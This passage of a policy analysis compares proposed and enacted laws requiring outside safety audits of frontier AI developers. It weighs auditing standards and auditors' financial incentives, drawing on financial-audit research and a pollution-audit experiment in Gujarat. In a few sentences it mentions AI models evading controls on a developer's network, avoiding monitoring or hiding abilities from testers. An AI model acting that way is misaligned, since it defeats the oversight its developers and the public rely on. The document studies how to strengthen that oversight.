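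California's approach gives auditors time to organise before anyone has to hire them, but the Illinois audits begin during that time. California's register may still be unfinished when a developer looks for its first Illinois auditor in early 2028.

On 7 December 2026, some California legislators introduced the Assure Act, which would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). The bill would also let state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. An auditor placed inside a company would be more like the FRONTIER Act's continuing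 assessor than the auditor that Illinois requires developers to bring in each year.

A separate California bill would limit how much computing power the five fastest-moving AI companies could use for AI that improves itself. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that those companies would also have to file monthly safety reports and have them independently verified. The same small group of specialists would have to do this verification, which would take much more work than a yearly audit.

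Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code therefore covers smaller models, but the outsiders evaluate only the model, not the company.

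| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Which developers | What they must buy | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits from January 2028 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue in the previous year | Yearly compliance audit | Pay cannot depend on results |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Introduced July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations; over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit | Pay cannot depend on results |
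| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Introduced July 2026 | As above, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Compliance audit plus continuing adequacy assessment | Licensed assessor; no payment clause for the assessment |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | None directly | Nothing | State oversight of IVOs and a register of auditors |
| California Assure Act | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Major AI companies | Outside safety auditors inside the company | Officials could halt training in an emergency |
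| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, for signatories | Developers of models with systemic risk | Outside evaluation of models | Exception if no qualified evaluator is available |

### What the auditor measures against

Financial auditors work with two kinds of rules. Accounting rules set out what a company's accounts should look like, which is why people could call WorldCom's accounts wrong. Auditing standards set out how the auditor checks the accounts, for instance how to choose a sample and what to write down.

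Auditors who test internal controls under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also need a description of good controls. They use a recognised control framework, usually one that COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations, first published in 1992. Congress passed Section 404 ten years later, when a framework already existed.

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". "Generally accepted auditing standards" is already the name of American accountants' rules for auditing financial statements. Much in those rules would transfer to AI, since an auditor of a developer should also be independent, plan the work, gather enough evidence and keep a record of it. But the rules contain no method for finding out whether a model is hiding an ability or whether a thief could copy its weights.

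Better auditing standards would not be enough on their own, because they only govern how an auditor investigates. An auditor could follow excellent procedures and learn exactly how a developer protects its model weights, but still have no accepted rule for judging whether that protection is adequate.

Industry groups raised this problem while the Illinois bill was moving through the legislature. Chamber of Progress called the audit rule "all liability and no standards", and a TechNet representative objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The complaint fits an adequacy assessment better than it fits the Illinois audit. The Illinois auditor mostly checks the developer's conduct against the act and the developer's own framework, and records often show whether a developer did what it wrote down. The auditor does have to make a subjective decision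 about whether a deviation is "material" and whether compliance was "substantial", terms the legislature did not define or quantify.

The FRONTIER Act requires its compliance auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The list leaves out "standards", apparently because the field has no generally accepted ones. This wording describes the field more accurately, but it gives the auditor even less to follow.

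Two existing documents could fill part of the gap. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems. It sets minimum conditions for an outside assessor's independence, access to the system and freedom to report openly. A developer and auditor could write it into their contract. It would help most with the terms that evaluators have so far had to negotiate separately with each developer.

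In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an auditor's conclusions. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the best of current practice. Higher levels require more access and longer work, and at level 4 the auditor checks continuously and should be able to catch a developer that is trying to deceive it. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The Illinois act does not specify a level, so two auditors could reach the same favourable conclusion, one after reading policy documents for two weeks and the other after months with the developer's staff and systems. The act requires auditors to disclose their methods, so a careful reader could tell the two reports apart unless the developer has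 redacted that part.

AEF-1 makes it more likely that an assessor can work freely, and the Assurance Levels describe how thoroughly the assessor investigated. Neither contains safety rules comparable to accounting rules. An auditor could satisfy AEF-1 and work at Assurance Level 2 without any agreed standard for how strong a safeguard against biological misuse has to be.

American accounting principles were also mostly written after audits became compulsory, but the SEC took responsibility for getting them written. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and for IVOs' assessments. In California, an early version of AB 1405 set minimum standards for AI audits under state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The Illinois act does not assign any agency to set standards. Unless someone volunteers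 to do so, the first auditors there will write their own procedures and check developers mostly against the developers' own frameworks.

### One promise under both kinds of assessment

The Illinois act requires every large developer's framework to address internal use of its models. A model can do damage before any customer sees it, for example by evading the controls on the company's own network. A framework might therefore promise to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before staff use it.

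A compliance auditor would begin with a list of the models the developer trained that year. Even if every model on the list has a test report, the list could leave a model out, so the auditor would compare it with records of how the developer used its computing power, looking for large training runs that produced no listed model.

Next the auditor compares each model's test date with logs of when employees first used it. Eleven models were tested before use, but engineers began using the twelfth three days before anyone tested it. The failure rate is 1 in 12, or about 8%, which would pass a 10% limit but fail a 5% one, and a financial auditor might use either. The percentage is also a poor guide because the one failure could matter more than the 11 successes if the twelfth model was the most capable of the year.

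The auditor would then find out how the failure happened. Perhaps the system lets any engineer open a new model without approval, in which case the other 11 tests were done in time partly by luck. The required assessment of internal controls should reveal this kind of weakness. The auditor might also learn that staff had used several half-trained versions of the models without testing them. Whether this broke the promise depends on what the developer meant by "every frontier model" in the framework it wrote.

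After all this, the auditor could reasonably conclude that the developer had substantially complied, and describe the late test as a deviation.

Now suppose that each test was 60 multiple-choice questions about biology, which a model answered in a few minutes. Nobody tested whether the models could break into a network or would try to avoid monitoring. One model scored higher than most experts, and the staff started using it that afternoon, because the developer's framework included a promise to test but didn't specify what would happen if the result was bad. None of this breaks the promise, so the developer would have earned a clean report if it had tested the twelfth model on time.

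An IVO carrying out an adequacy assessment would have to examine the tests themselves. It would ask whether 60 questions could reveal the dangers the developer claims to be watching for, and whether the testers tried seriously to draw out the model's full abilities. It would also check who can delay the use of a model after a worrying result, and whether the developer retests a model after giving it new tools. It might recommend tests for cyberattacks and evasion, and a score above which staff may not use the model until new safeguards are in place. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it would do.

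A developer can also do better in the compliance audit by promising less. Suppose a second company's framework promises two weeks of testing by outside specialists before any internal use of a model. The company does this for 11 models but gives the twelfth only ten days. Its audit report records a deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty, while the company with the 60 questions has a clean record. A lawyer would therefore advise either company to make next year's framework vaguer.

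Publishing the frameworks limits this somewhat. Anyone can compare them and see which company promised more, and a developer that materially weakens its framework has to publish its reasons within 30 days. The Illinois act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that gave its model only a short quiz could not safely call that rigorous testing. These checks depend on someone outside the company reading the documents closely. Investors read accounts closely because they have money at stake, but few people have a comparable reason to study an AI developer's testing policy.

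### Judging whether safeguards are adequate

Adequacy assessments would avoid the problem of weak promises, but they need a definition of "adequate". Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. One way to apply this test is to multiply the harm from a catastrophe by its probability and compare the result with the benefits.

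Take a model with expected benefits of $5 billion a year that might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The answer depends on the yearly probability:

$1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million

$1 trillion × 1/100 = $10 billion

The model passes easily if the risk is 1 in 10,000 and fails if it is 1 in 100. An IVO would have to judge which figure is closer to the truth, and two competent assessors could easily differ by that much. A financial auditor who projects a $60,000 error from a sample has counted some errors, whereas an IVO has no sample of AI catastrophes to count.

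The definition also allows weaker safeguards for more valuable models. If the same model had expected benefits of $50 billion, it would pass at either probability. Its developer could even decline a cheap fix that would halve the risk, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A requirement to adopt any safeguard that costs little compared with the harm it prevents would address this, although assessors would still need to estimate the harm.

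Financial auditing offers some encouragement, because auditors already judge whether a company's controls are adequate. Under Section 404, the auditor has to decide whether those controls would be likely to prevent or catch a material error in the accounts, not just whether the company follows its own manual. If the manual allowed one employee to approve and pay the same invoice, the auditor could object even if everyone obeyed it. Auditors have done this for two decades, though companies have complained about the cost. They can do it because "material" refers to a sum of money and because COSO's framework describes what sound controls contain.

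The FRONTIER Act uses some of this vocabulary. IVOs would have to report any "material weakness", auditors' term for a serious flaw in internal controls, but the bill does not define it for AI. It would instead let each organisation applying for a licence propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Commerce Department would approve or reject. Allowing several methods makes sense while nobody knows which is best, but a developer could look for the approved IVO with the most lenient tests, unless the department's minimum requirements were demanding enough to make the choice unimportant.

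Those minimum requirements could also help auditors at the lower tier catch inadequate testing. Suppose a regulation specified that testing before internal use must cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that a result above a stated threshold must delay use. A compliance auditor could see that 60 biology questions fell short without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would order such requirements for frameworks, but it would have the compliance auditor check only whether a developer had followed its framework, not whether the framework met the requirements. For a large developer with no IVO, the department would have to find the shortfall itself. Adding one sentence to the bill could require the auditor to check the framework against the requirements too.

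## Choosing who hires and pays the auditor

Illinois will let each large developer choose and pay its own safety auditor, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act would do the same for its compliance audits. Under either law, an auditor that reported problems would still be paid for that year's audit, but the developer might not hire it again the next year.

### What an auditor loses by reporting bad news

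The standard account of this pressure comes from DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) and a companion paper. As *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains it, an auditor spends much of the first year learning a new client's business, which makes later audits cheaper. Audit firms competing for the client therefore bid less than the first audit will cost them, expecting to recover the loss in later years, when the fee exceeds the cost. An auditor whose client leaves early never recovers the loss, so the client can apply pressure by threatening to leave.

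Invented numbers show how strong the pressure can be. Suppose an auditor expects a profit of $1 million a year from an AI developer for the next five years. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the auditor discounts it at 8% a year:

$1 million × (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) ÷ 0.08 ≈ $4.0 million

The auditor then finds a serious breach. If reporting it brings a 50% chance of dismissal, honesty has an expected cost of $2.0 million:

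50% × $4.0 million = $2.0 million

Silence has a cost too. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the silence comes to light, and that this would cost the auditor $50 million in penalties, damages and lost business:

2% × $50 million = $1.0 million

An auditor who cared only about money would keep quiet. Keeping quiet would stop being profitable once the chance of discovery passed 4%, because the expected loss would then exceed $2.0 million (4% of $50 million).

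Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately. Max Bazerman, a Harvard professor quoted by the Project On Government Oversight, argues that even the most honest auditors can be unintentionally biased, because accounting often requires subjective judgement. Assessing an AI developer's safeguards requires even more of it.

DeAngelo saw the auditor's other clients as a safeguard, because they might leave if they learned of the silence. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, also treats income spread over many clients as the key private incentive for good work. An auditor with 100 other clients, each also worth $4.0 million, could lose $400 million. Even without fines or lawsuits, silence would stop being profitable once the chance of discovery reached 0.5%. A specialist AI auditor with four other such clients would have only $16 million to lose, so without fines or lawsuits silence would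 be profitable until the chance of discovery reached 12.5%.

Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall as they learn a client's business. If costs don't fall, DeAngelo's explanation of the auditor's later profits is wrong. But an auditor who profits from a client still has something to lose, whatever the source of the profit.

The calculation changes if the developer cannot dismiss the auditor. Suppose an outside body assigns the auditor for a fixed term and decides who gets the work afterwards. If the developer has no influence over that body, an honest report puts none of the $4.0 million at risk, and even a small chance of discovery makes staying silent worse for the auditor than reporting honestly. The table uses the same figures except for the chance of losing the client. The chances are guesses, chosen to show how much difference they make.

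| Who decides whether the auditor stays | Chance that bad news costs the auditor the client | Expected loss from honesty | Silence stops paying when the chance of discovery passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | 50% | $2.0 million | 4% |
| A fairly independent board committee | 20% | $0.8 million | 1.6% |
| An outside body that the developer can lobby | 5% | $0.2 million | 0.4% |
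| An outside body that the developer cannot influence | 0% | $0 | 0% |

Assigning auditors does not rule out bribes. At a 2% chance of discovery, a payment of just over $1.0 million would make silence worthwhile for the auditor again. If regular re-checks of the auditor's work raised the chance of discovery to 20%, the bribe would have to exceed $10 million.

### Why a ban on result-based fees is not enough

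Now suppose the developer also offered a $500,000 bonus for a favourable report. Reporting honestly would then cost the auditor $2.5 million instead of $2.0 million, and the auditor would gain by staying silent as long as the chance of discovery was below 5%. Illinois forbids the bonus, which brings that threshold back to 4%. The ban is worth having, but the other $2.0 million comes entirely from work in future years, which the developer can still take away by hiring another auditor.

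Clients do leave auditors and inspectors who give them bad news. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, who reviewed research on audits in several fields, cite a study of car emissions tests. Owners were significantly less likely to return to a testing station that had failed their car. In financial auditing, companies are more likely to change auditors after a going-concern report, the warning that a company may not survive, according to research cited by Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*

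Reynolds and Francis found that auditors resist the pressure to go easy on large clients. They studied 6,747 American companies that used the largest accounting firms in 1996, and measured how much each client mattered to the local office that audited it. Measured by clients' sales, the average client made up about 8% of its local office's business, though no client made up even 0.2% of a whole firm's. Of the 2,439 companies that were losing money or running short of cash, 224 received a going-concern warning. Clients that mattered more to their office were more likely to get one, after allowing for their financial condition, which is the opposite of what would happen if fear of losing fees weakened audits. In the wider sample, auditors also seemed to give these clients less freedom to adjust their reported earnings. Reynolds and Francis concluded that offices feared lawsuits and damage to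 their reputation more than losing the fees.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but it is consistent with the calculation above. When a company goes bankrupt, everybody can see that its auditor gave no warning, so the chance of discovery is high. An AI developer's weak safeguard may cause no visible harm for years. The study compared important clients with less important ones and assumed that auditors were objective about the latter, so it could not have detected equal leniency towards all clients. To detect that, researchers would need to compare auditors chosen by their clients with auditors assigned by someone else.

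### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) made that comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

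Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Factories paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. The rules nevertheless looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

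The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
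- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some factories audited under the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of factories within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all the pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

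The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories that had not chosen them. The new system is therefore unlikely to have simply attracted better auditors.

The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely by reducing water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power more than 70% of the time when readings were over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they were only slightly over.

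Duflo and colleagues estimated that the system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They called these figures far from definitive, partly because the figures depend on uncertain estimates of the harm pollution does.

### How far Gujarat's lesson carries over

The four reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, although the researchers had not randomised its timing. Higher pay alone probably does not explain the improvement. Doing the work properly added an estimated 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while pay rose by only 21,000 on average. Without re-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to the factories.

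The parts of Gujarat's reform also depended on one another. If a pool had paid the auditors but factories had still chosen them, factories could have kept looking for lenient ones. Auditors who were randomly assigned but paid a low fee would have been tempted to skip measurements. A legislature that copied only the assignment, or only the pool, would therefore probably see less improvement than Gujarat did.

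Re-checking is the hardest part to copy in AI audits. A college technician could return to the same pipe within days, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI audit findings would allow a similar check. If the developer kept a copy of the model, a second team could rerun the same tests on it and check the original test dates against the usage logs.

But the most important findings are often judgements, such as whether the tests were hard enough or whether a manager could in practice have delayed a launch. Two competent, honest teams could disagree about these. If auditors earned an accuracy bonus based on such judgements, they might learn to guess what the second team would say. The second team should instead check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence and reported it fairly.

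The American rules create further obstacles. Illinois lets developers limit notes and copies, and those limits would leave a second team with little to check. The ban on result-based fees might rule out an accuracy bonus, since the bonus depends on what the audit finds. Lawmakers could avoid this by banning only payments that depend on whether the report is favourable.

Honest reports also changed behaviour in Gujarat because the worst polluters faced closure. Illinois relies on civil penalties, so a developer might carry on as before despite an honest report if delaying a model would cost it more than the penalty.

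### The developer's managers or its board

Developers' managers currently arrange most outside assessments. They know which specialists they need and can give them access quickly, but they can also decide what the specialists examine. Raji and colleagues describe an audit commissioned by HireVue, which sells software for interviewing job applicants. The auditor reviewed the company's documents on only one of its hiring assessments and did not independently examine its data or models. HireVue also controlled how the public learned of the results.

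An assessor can be under pressure even if the developer pays nothing. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors need developers' cooperation to get access to future models, and might soften their findings to keep that cooperation. A non-profit funded entirely by donations could therefore have as strong a reason to soften its findings as a firm that charges fees. A law that changes who pays the auditor should also guarantee the auditor's access to models.

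If managers keep choosing the auditor, the state can still limit their choice to accredited auditors. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in fields from finance to organic food and found that every scheme in which the audited party chose and paid the auditor also required some form of accreditation, but Illinois has no accreditation for AI auditors.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act instead gave the choice of auditor to an audit committee of independent directors. The committee can refuse when managers want to replace an auditor who has annoyed them, and the auditor can report managers' misconduct to it. If the committee lowered the chance of dismissal from 50% to 20%, as in the table, reporting the breach would cost the auditor in the example $0.8 million, less than the $1.0 million cost of staying silent.

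Committees are probably not that independent. Robert Conway, a former audit partner and PCAOB official, told the Project On Government Oversight that most committees still ask managers whether to keep the auditor, and that most auditors know it. The directors often want to stay on good terms with the chief executive, who may have helped put them on the board. In one case, the SEC charged the accounting firm EY with improperly obtaining confidential details of rival bids from a company's chief accounting officer. EY, which had also helped write the company's invitation to bid, won the audit.

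A board committee also suits financial audits better than AI audits. It represents shareholders, the people most likely to lose money from false accounts. If an AI model helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims will have no connection to the company. Shareholders might gain from a quick launch and a lenient audit, and a committee that served them faithfully would then have the wrong priorities. Directors with a legal duty to consider public safety might do better, but they would still sit on the developer's board.

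### Customers

Businesses that use AI models could pay for audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues mention customers in high-stakes or regulated industries, such as a hospital that needs a model to give reliable medical information. These customers want to know about problems before they rely on the product.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that who pays matters. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and some charge the borrower while others charge investors. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose findings Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. Differences in the agencies' methods would not easily explain this pattern.

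Investors buy ratings because they bear the losses if a borrower fails, but an AI developer's customers would bear only some of the losses from a catastrophe. A hospital has good reason to pay for tests of a model's medical accuracy, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger attack a power grid. An unreleased model also has no customers to pay for tests. And each customer would be tempted to wait for another to pay, since a published report would be useful to all of them.

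Governments are an exception because they buy AI and are also responsible for public safety. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits in their contracts, with the strictest rules for areas such as health and defence. A developer could avoid these rules by giving up government work, so the rules would supplement a general audit law rather than replace it.

### Insurers

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, which gives them a reason to hire strict auditors. For example, after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), the association grew into TÜV, the German system of independent safety inspection.

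Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, has proposed a similar arrangement for financial audits, according to the Project On Government Oversight. A company could buy insurance that compensated investors if its accounts turned out to be false. The company would choose an auditor from the insurer's approved list, but the insurer would hire and pay the auditor and then bill the company. The company would have to publish the policy's size and price, so investors could see how confident the insurer was in the accounts.

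The Project On Government Oversight worries that once the auditor has approved the accounts and the insurer has covered them, both would lose money if anyone found a mistake. Ronen replied that an insurer who hid a problem would be aiding fraud and could face catastrophic liability. That risk may be enough to deter an insurer from hiding clear fraud, but it is less reassuring for a doubtful safety judgement, which an insurer could leave unchallenged without hiding anything.

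AI catastrophes raise a bigger difficulty, because they could cost far more than any insurer would agree to pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage in a year, and the developer's policy covers at most $1 billion. An extra audit test costs $2 million and would lead to a fix that halves the risk:

Saving to everyone: $100 billion × 1/2,000 = $50 million

Saving to the insurer: $1 billion × 1/2,000 = $500,000

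The test is worth more to society than it costs, but the insurer would lose $1.5 million by paying for it. Insurers therefore look more useful for frequent, moderate harms than for the rare disasters that the Illinois act covers.

A developer that doesn't expect to be held liable for a catastrophe has little reason to buy insurance, so Koivula and Tlaie want laws that make clear who pays for harm caused by advanced AI. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to answer these requests quickly. A legislature that wanted insurers to hire the auditors would first have to make insurance compulsory and find companies willing to sell it.

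### A common fund

Developers could also pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. Gujarat's central pool paid auditors this way on a small scale, although its money was raised for the study, not collected from the factories. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could support a large expansion of AI auditing. The fund could also pay for things that no single developer has much reason to buy, such as new testing methods.

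Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, to which each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that annual capital spending at the top companies ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would select and pay the assessors, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial funding.

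The fund must choose the auditors as well as pay them. If it only paid, each developer could still pick the most lenient auditor, and the other contributors would share the bill. That could be worse than having developers pay their auditors directly, because a developer would no longer save money by choosing a cheaper one.

One weakness of the proposal is that contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessment could stop paying. If five companies each gave $20 million and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. Its managers might start choosing gentler assessors to avoid such losses. A law making contributions compulsory would remove this threat.

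Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge. A company that builds its own data centres would pay a lot, while a developer that rents the same computing power might pay very little. Under a levy based on the computing power used to train and run models, the two would pay more similar amounts, though the state would need a reliable way to measure that use.

### Assignment by a regulator

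A regulator could go further than a fund and assign auditors itself. Accounting professor Michael Doron wants the PCAOB to do this for public companies, partly because of the results in Gujarat, according to the Project On Government Oversight. The board already collects fees from these companies and inspects auditors' work. It could keep auditors who did well, replace those who did badly, and set audit fees high enough that firms had no need to cut corners. Companies could raise concerns about their auditor, but the board would decide who audits them.

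At a hearing in 1933, a senator suggested letting the Federal Trade Commission choose companies' auditors. In 2018, the accounting firm Grant Thornton supported a similar plan for large British companies, although it was a smaller rival of the Big Four and stood to win business from the change. Raji and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or paying the auditors from a central fund.

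The strongest objection is that developers would try to influence the regulator instead. They could lobby it, complain to politicians about strict auditors or offer its staff better-paid jobs. A captured regulator could do more damage than one timid auditor, because it would choose the auditors for every developer. Choosing by lot from a list of qualified auditors offers some protection, because a developer that wanted a particular auditor would have to influence the list rather than a single decision. The regulator could also publish the list.

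Developers would also object to opening their most sensitive records to a firm they had not chosen. They should be able to reject an auditor for a stated reason, such as poor security or a link to a competitor, and the agency should then draw another name. A developer with an unlimited right to reject auditors could keep rejecting them until it got a lenient one.

One-year appointments worked in Gujarat partly because textile factories are similar to one another. An AI auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. A term of three to five years would let the auditor use what it had learned, provided that the developer could not end the appointment early or influence the auditor's next assignment.

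A government could instead employ the auditors itself. The UK AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Government auditors would have no fees to lose, but politicians would control their budget, and a single American state might struggle to hire enough of them.

Brundage and colleagues want urgent research before they recommend any of these models. Their caution is understandable, since the best experiment, in Gujarat, tested audits of industrial pollution. But Illinois has in effect already chosen to let developers hire and pay their own auditors, the model that performed worst in that experiment. The state could improve on it before 2028 without settling every question. An agency could assign auditors at random from an approved list, developers could pay a fixed fee into a pool,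 and a second team could re-check part of each audit. A less ambitious law could leave the first choice of auditor to the developer but require a fixed term and the attorney general's consent to any early dismissal. This would protect the auditor during the term, but the developer would regain its leverage at renewal unless the law also barred a second term.

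## Limiting the auditor's other ties to the developer

An auditor that a developer cannot dismiss may still have reasons to please it. The auditor might sell the developer advice, its staff might own the developer's shares or hope to work there, and its research might depend on early access to the next model. Financial regulators have rules against many of these ties. AI auditing could adopt some of these rules with little downside, but others would disqualify many of the few people who know how to audit an AI developer.

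### Selling advice to an audit client

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans auditors from selling many non-audit services to the companies they audit. The ban addresses two dangers that Andersen's consulting for Enron had exposed. An auditor that also consults for a client has extra income to lose, and it may have to check its own work. The European Union bans a longer list of services and caps the rest at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. A company that pays €1 million a year for its audit can therefore buy at most €700,000 of other services a year from its auditor.

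The evidence for these bans is weaker than their popularity suggests. In 2001 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used these disclosures to study 3,074 companies. Those that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts. They also made larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that a company's ordinary business does not explain. Both are signs that managers may be manipulating reported profits, though neither proves it.

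*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined 1,158 companies in financial distress. If consulting income made auditors timid, those who earned more of it should have given fewer going-concern warnings. The study found no significant link between consulting income and these warnings.

Both results could be right, since an auditor is less likely to be caught allowing a flattering adjustment than omitting a warning before a bankruptcy. But *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) found that the first result, the link with accruals, largely disappeared after adjusting for each company's performance.

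*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. Fees for financial computer systems and internal audit, two services that Congress had banned, were not significantly linked to corrections. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax work made fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work.

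None of these researchers could assign consulting contracts at random, and one failure like Enron would barely change an average over thousands of companies. The better argument for a ban is that nobody should judge a system they designed. A ban does not prevent every violation. In 2019, PwC paid $7.9 million to settle SEC charges over 19 engagements for 15 audit clients. In one engagement, its staff had made decisions about the design of software for a client's financial reporting.

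AI needs a narrower ban on auditors' other ties to their clients than finance has. A specialist who helped one developer build its safeguards should not audit that developer for some years, but could still audit its competitors. The rule should also let auditors identify faults but not fix them. Illinois requires auditors to recommend improvements, so an auditor may have to say that a monitoring system misses certain attacks. If the auditor then designs the replacement, it will be auditing its own work the following year.

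### Replacing the partner or the whole firm

Sarbanes-Oxley's five-year limit on lead partners guards against excessive trust in a client and reluctance to contradict earlier reports, but the firm may stay.

*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) tested a similar rule in China, where data were available on how often auditors had made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner probably took more care because a successor was about to read the files.

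Partner rotation may be impossible for an AI auditor with only one or two people able to lead an audit. In the US, the SEC already exempts accounting firms from rotation if they have fewer than five public audit clients and fewer than ten partners, provided that the PCAOB reviews each affected audit at least every three years. An AI law could copy both the exemption and its condition, so that someone other than the lead auditor would still review the work.

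The European Union also requires companies to change audit firms, generally after ten years, though member states may allow up to 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender. Italy has required firm rotation since 1975. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new Italian auditors worked about 17% more hours than usual in their first year but charged about 16% less. Companies' reported earnings were also of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's term. DeAngelo's theory predicts the low first-year fee, and the lower earnings quality suggests that new auditors took years to learn what their predecessors had known.

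Until 1995, Spain limited audit firms to nine years with the same client. *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?* (Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera, 2009) found that auditors of distressed Spanish companies were no more likely to give going-concern warnings under the limit than after its repeal. In the United States, the PCAOB suggested mandatory firm rotation in 2011. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid it, and the board dropped the idea.

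This evidence applies to any plan to give AI auditors fixed, non-renewable terms, because such terms are a form of compulsory rotation and some knowledge of the developer would be lost with each change of auditor. The European rules reduce this loss by requiring the outgoing auditor to give its successor access to relevant information. But an Illinois auditor would have little to pass on if its client had forbidden it to take notes or copies.

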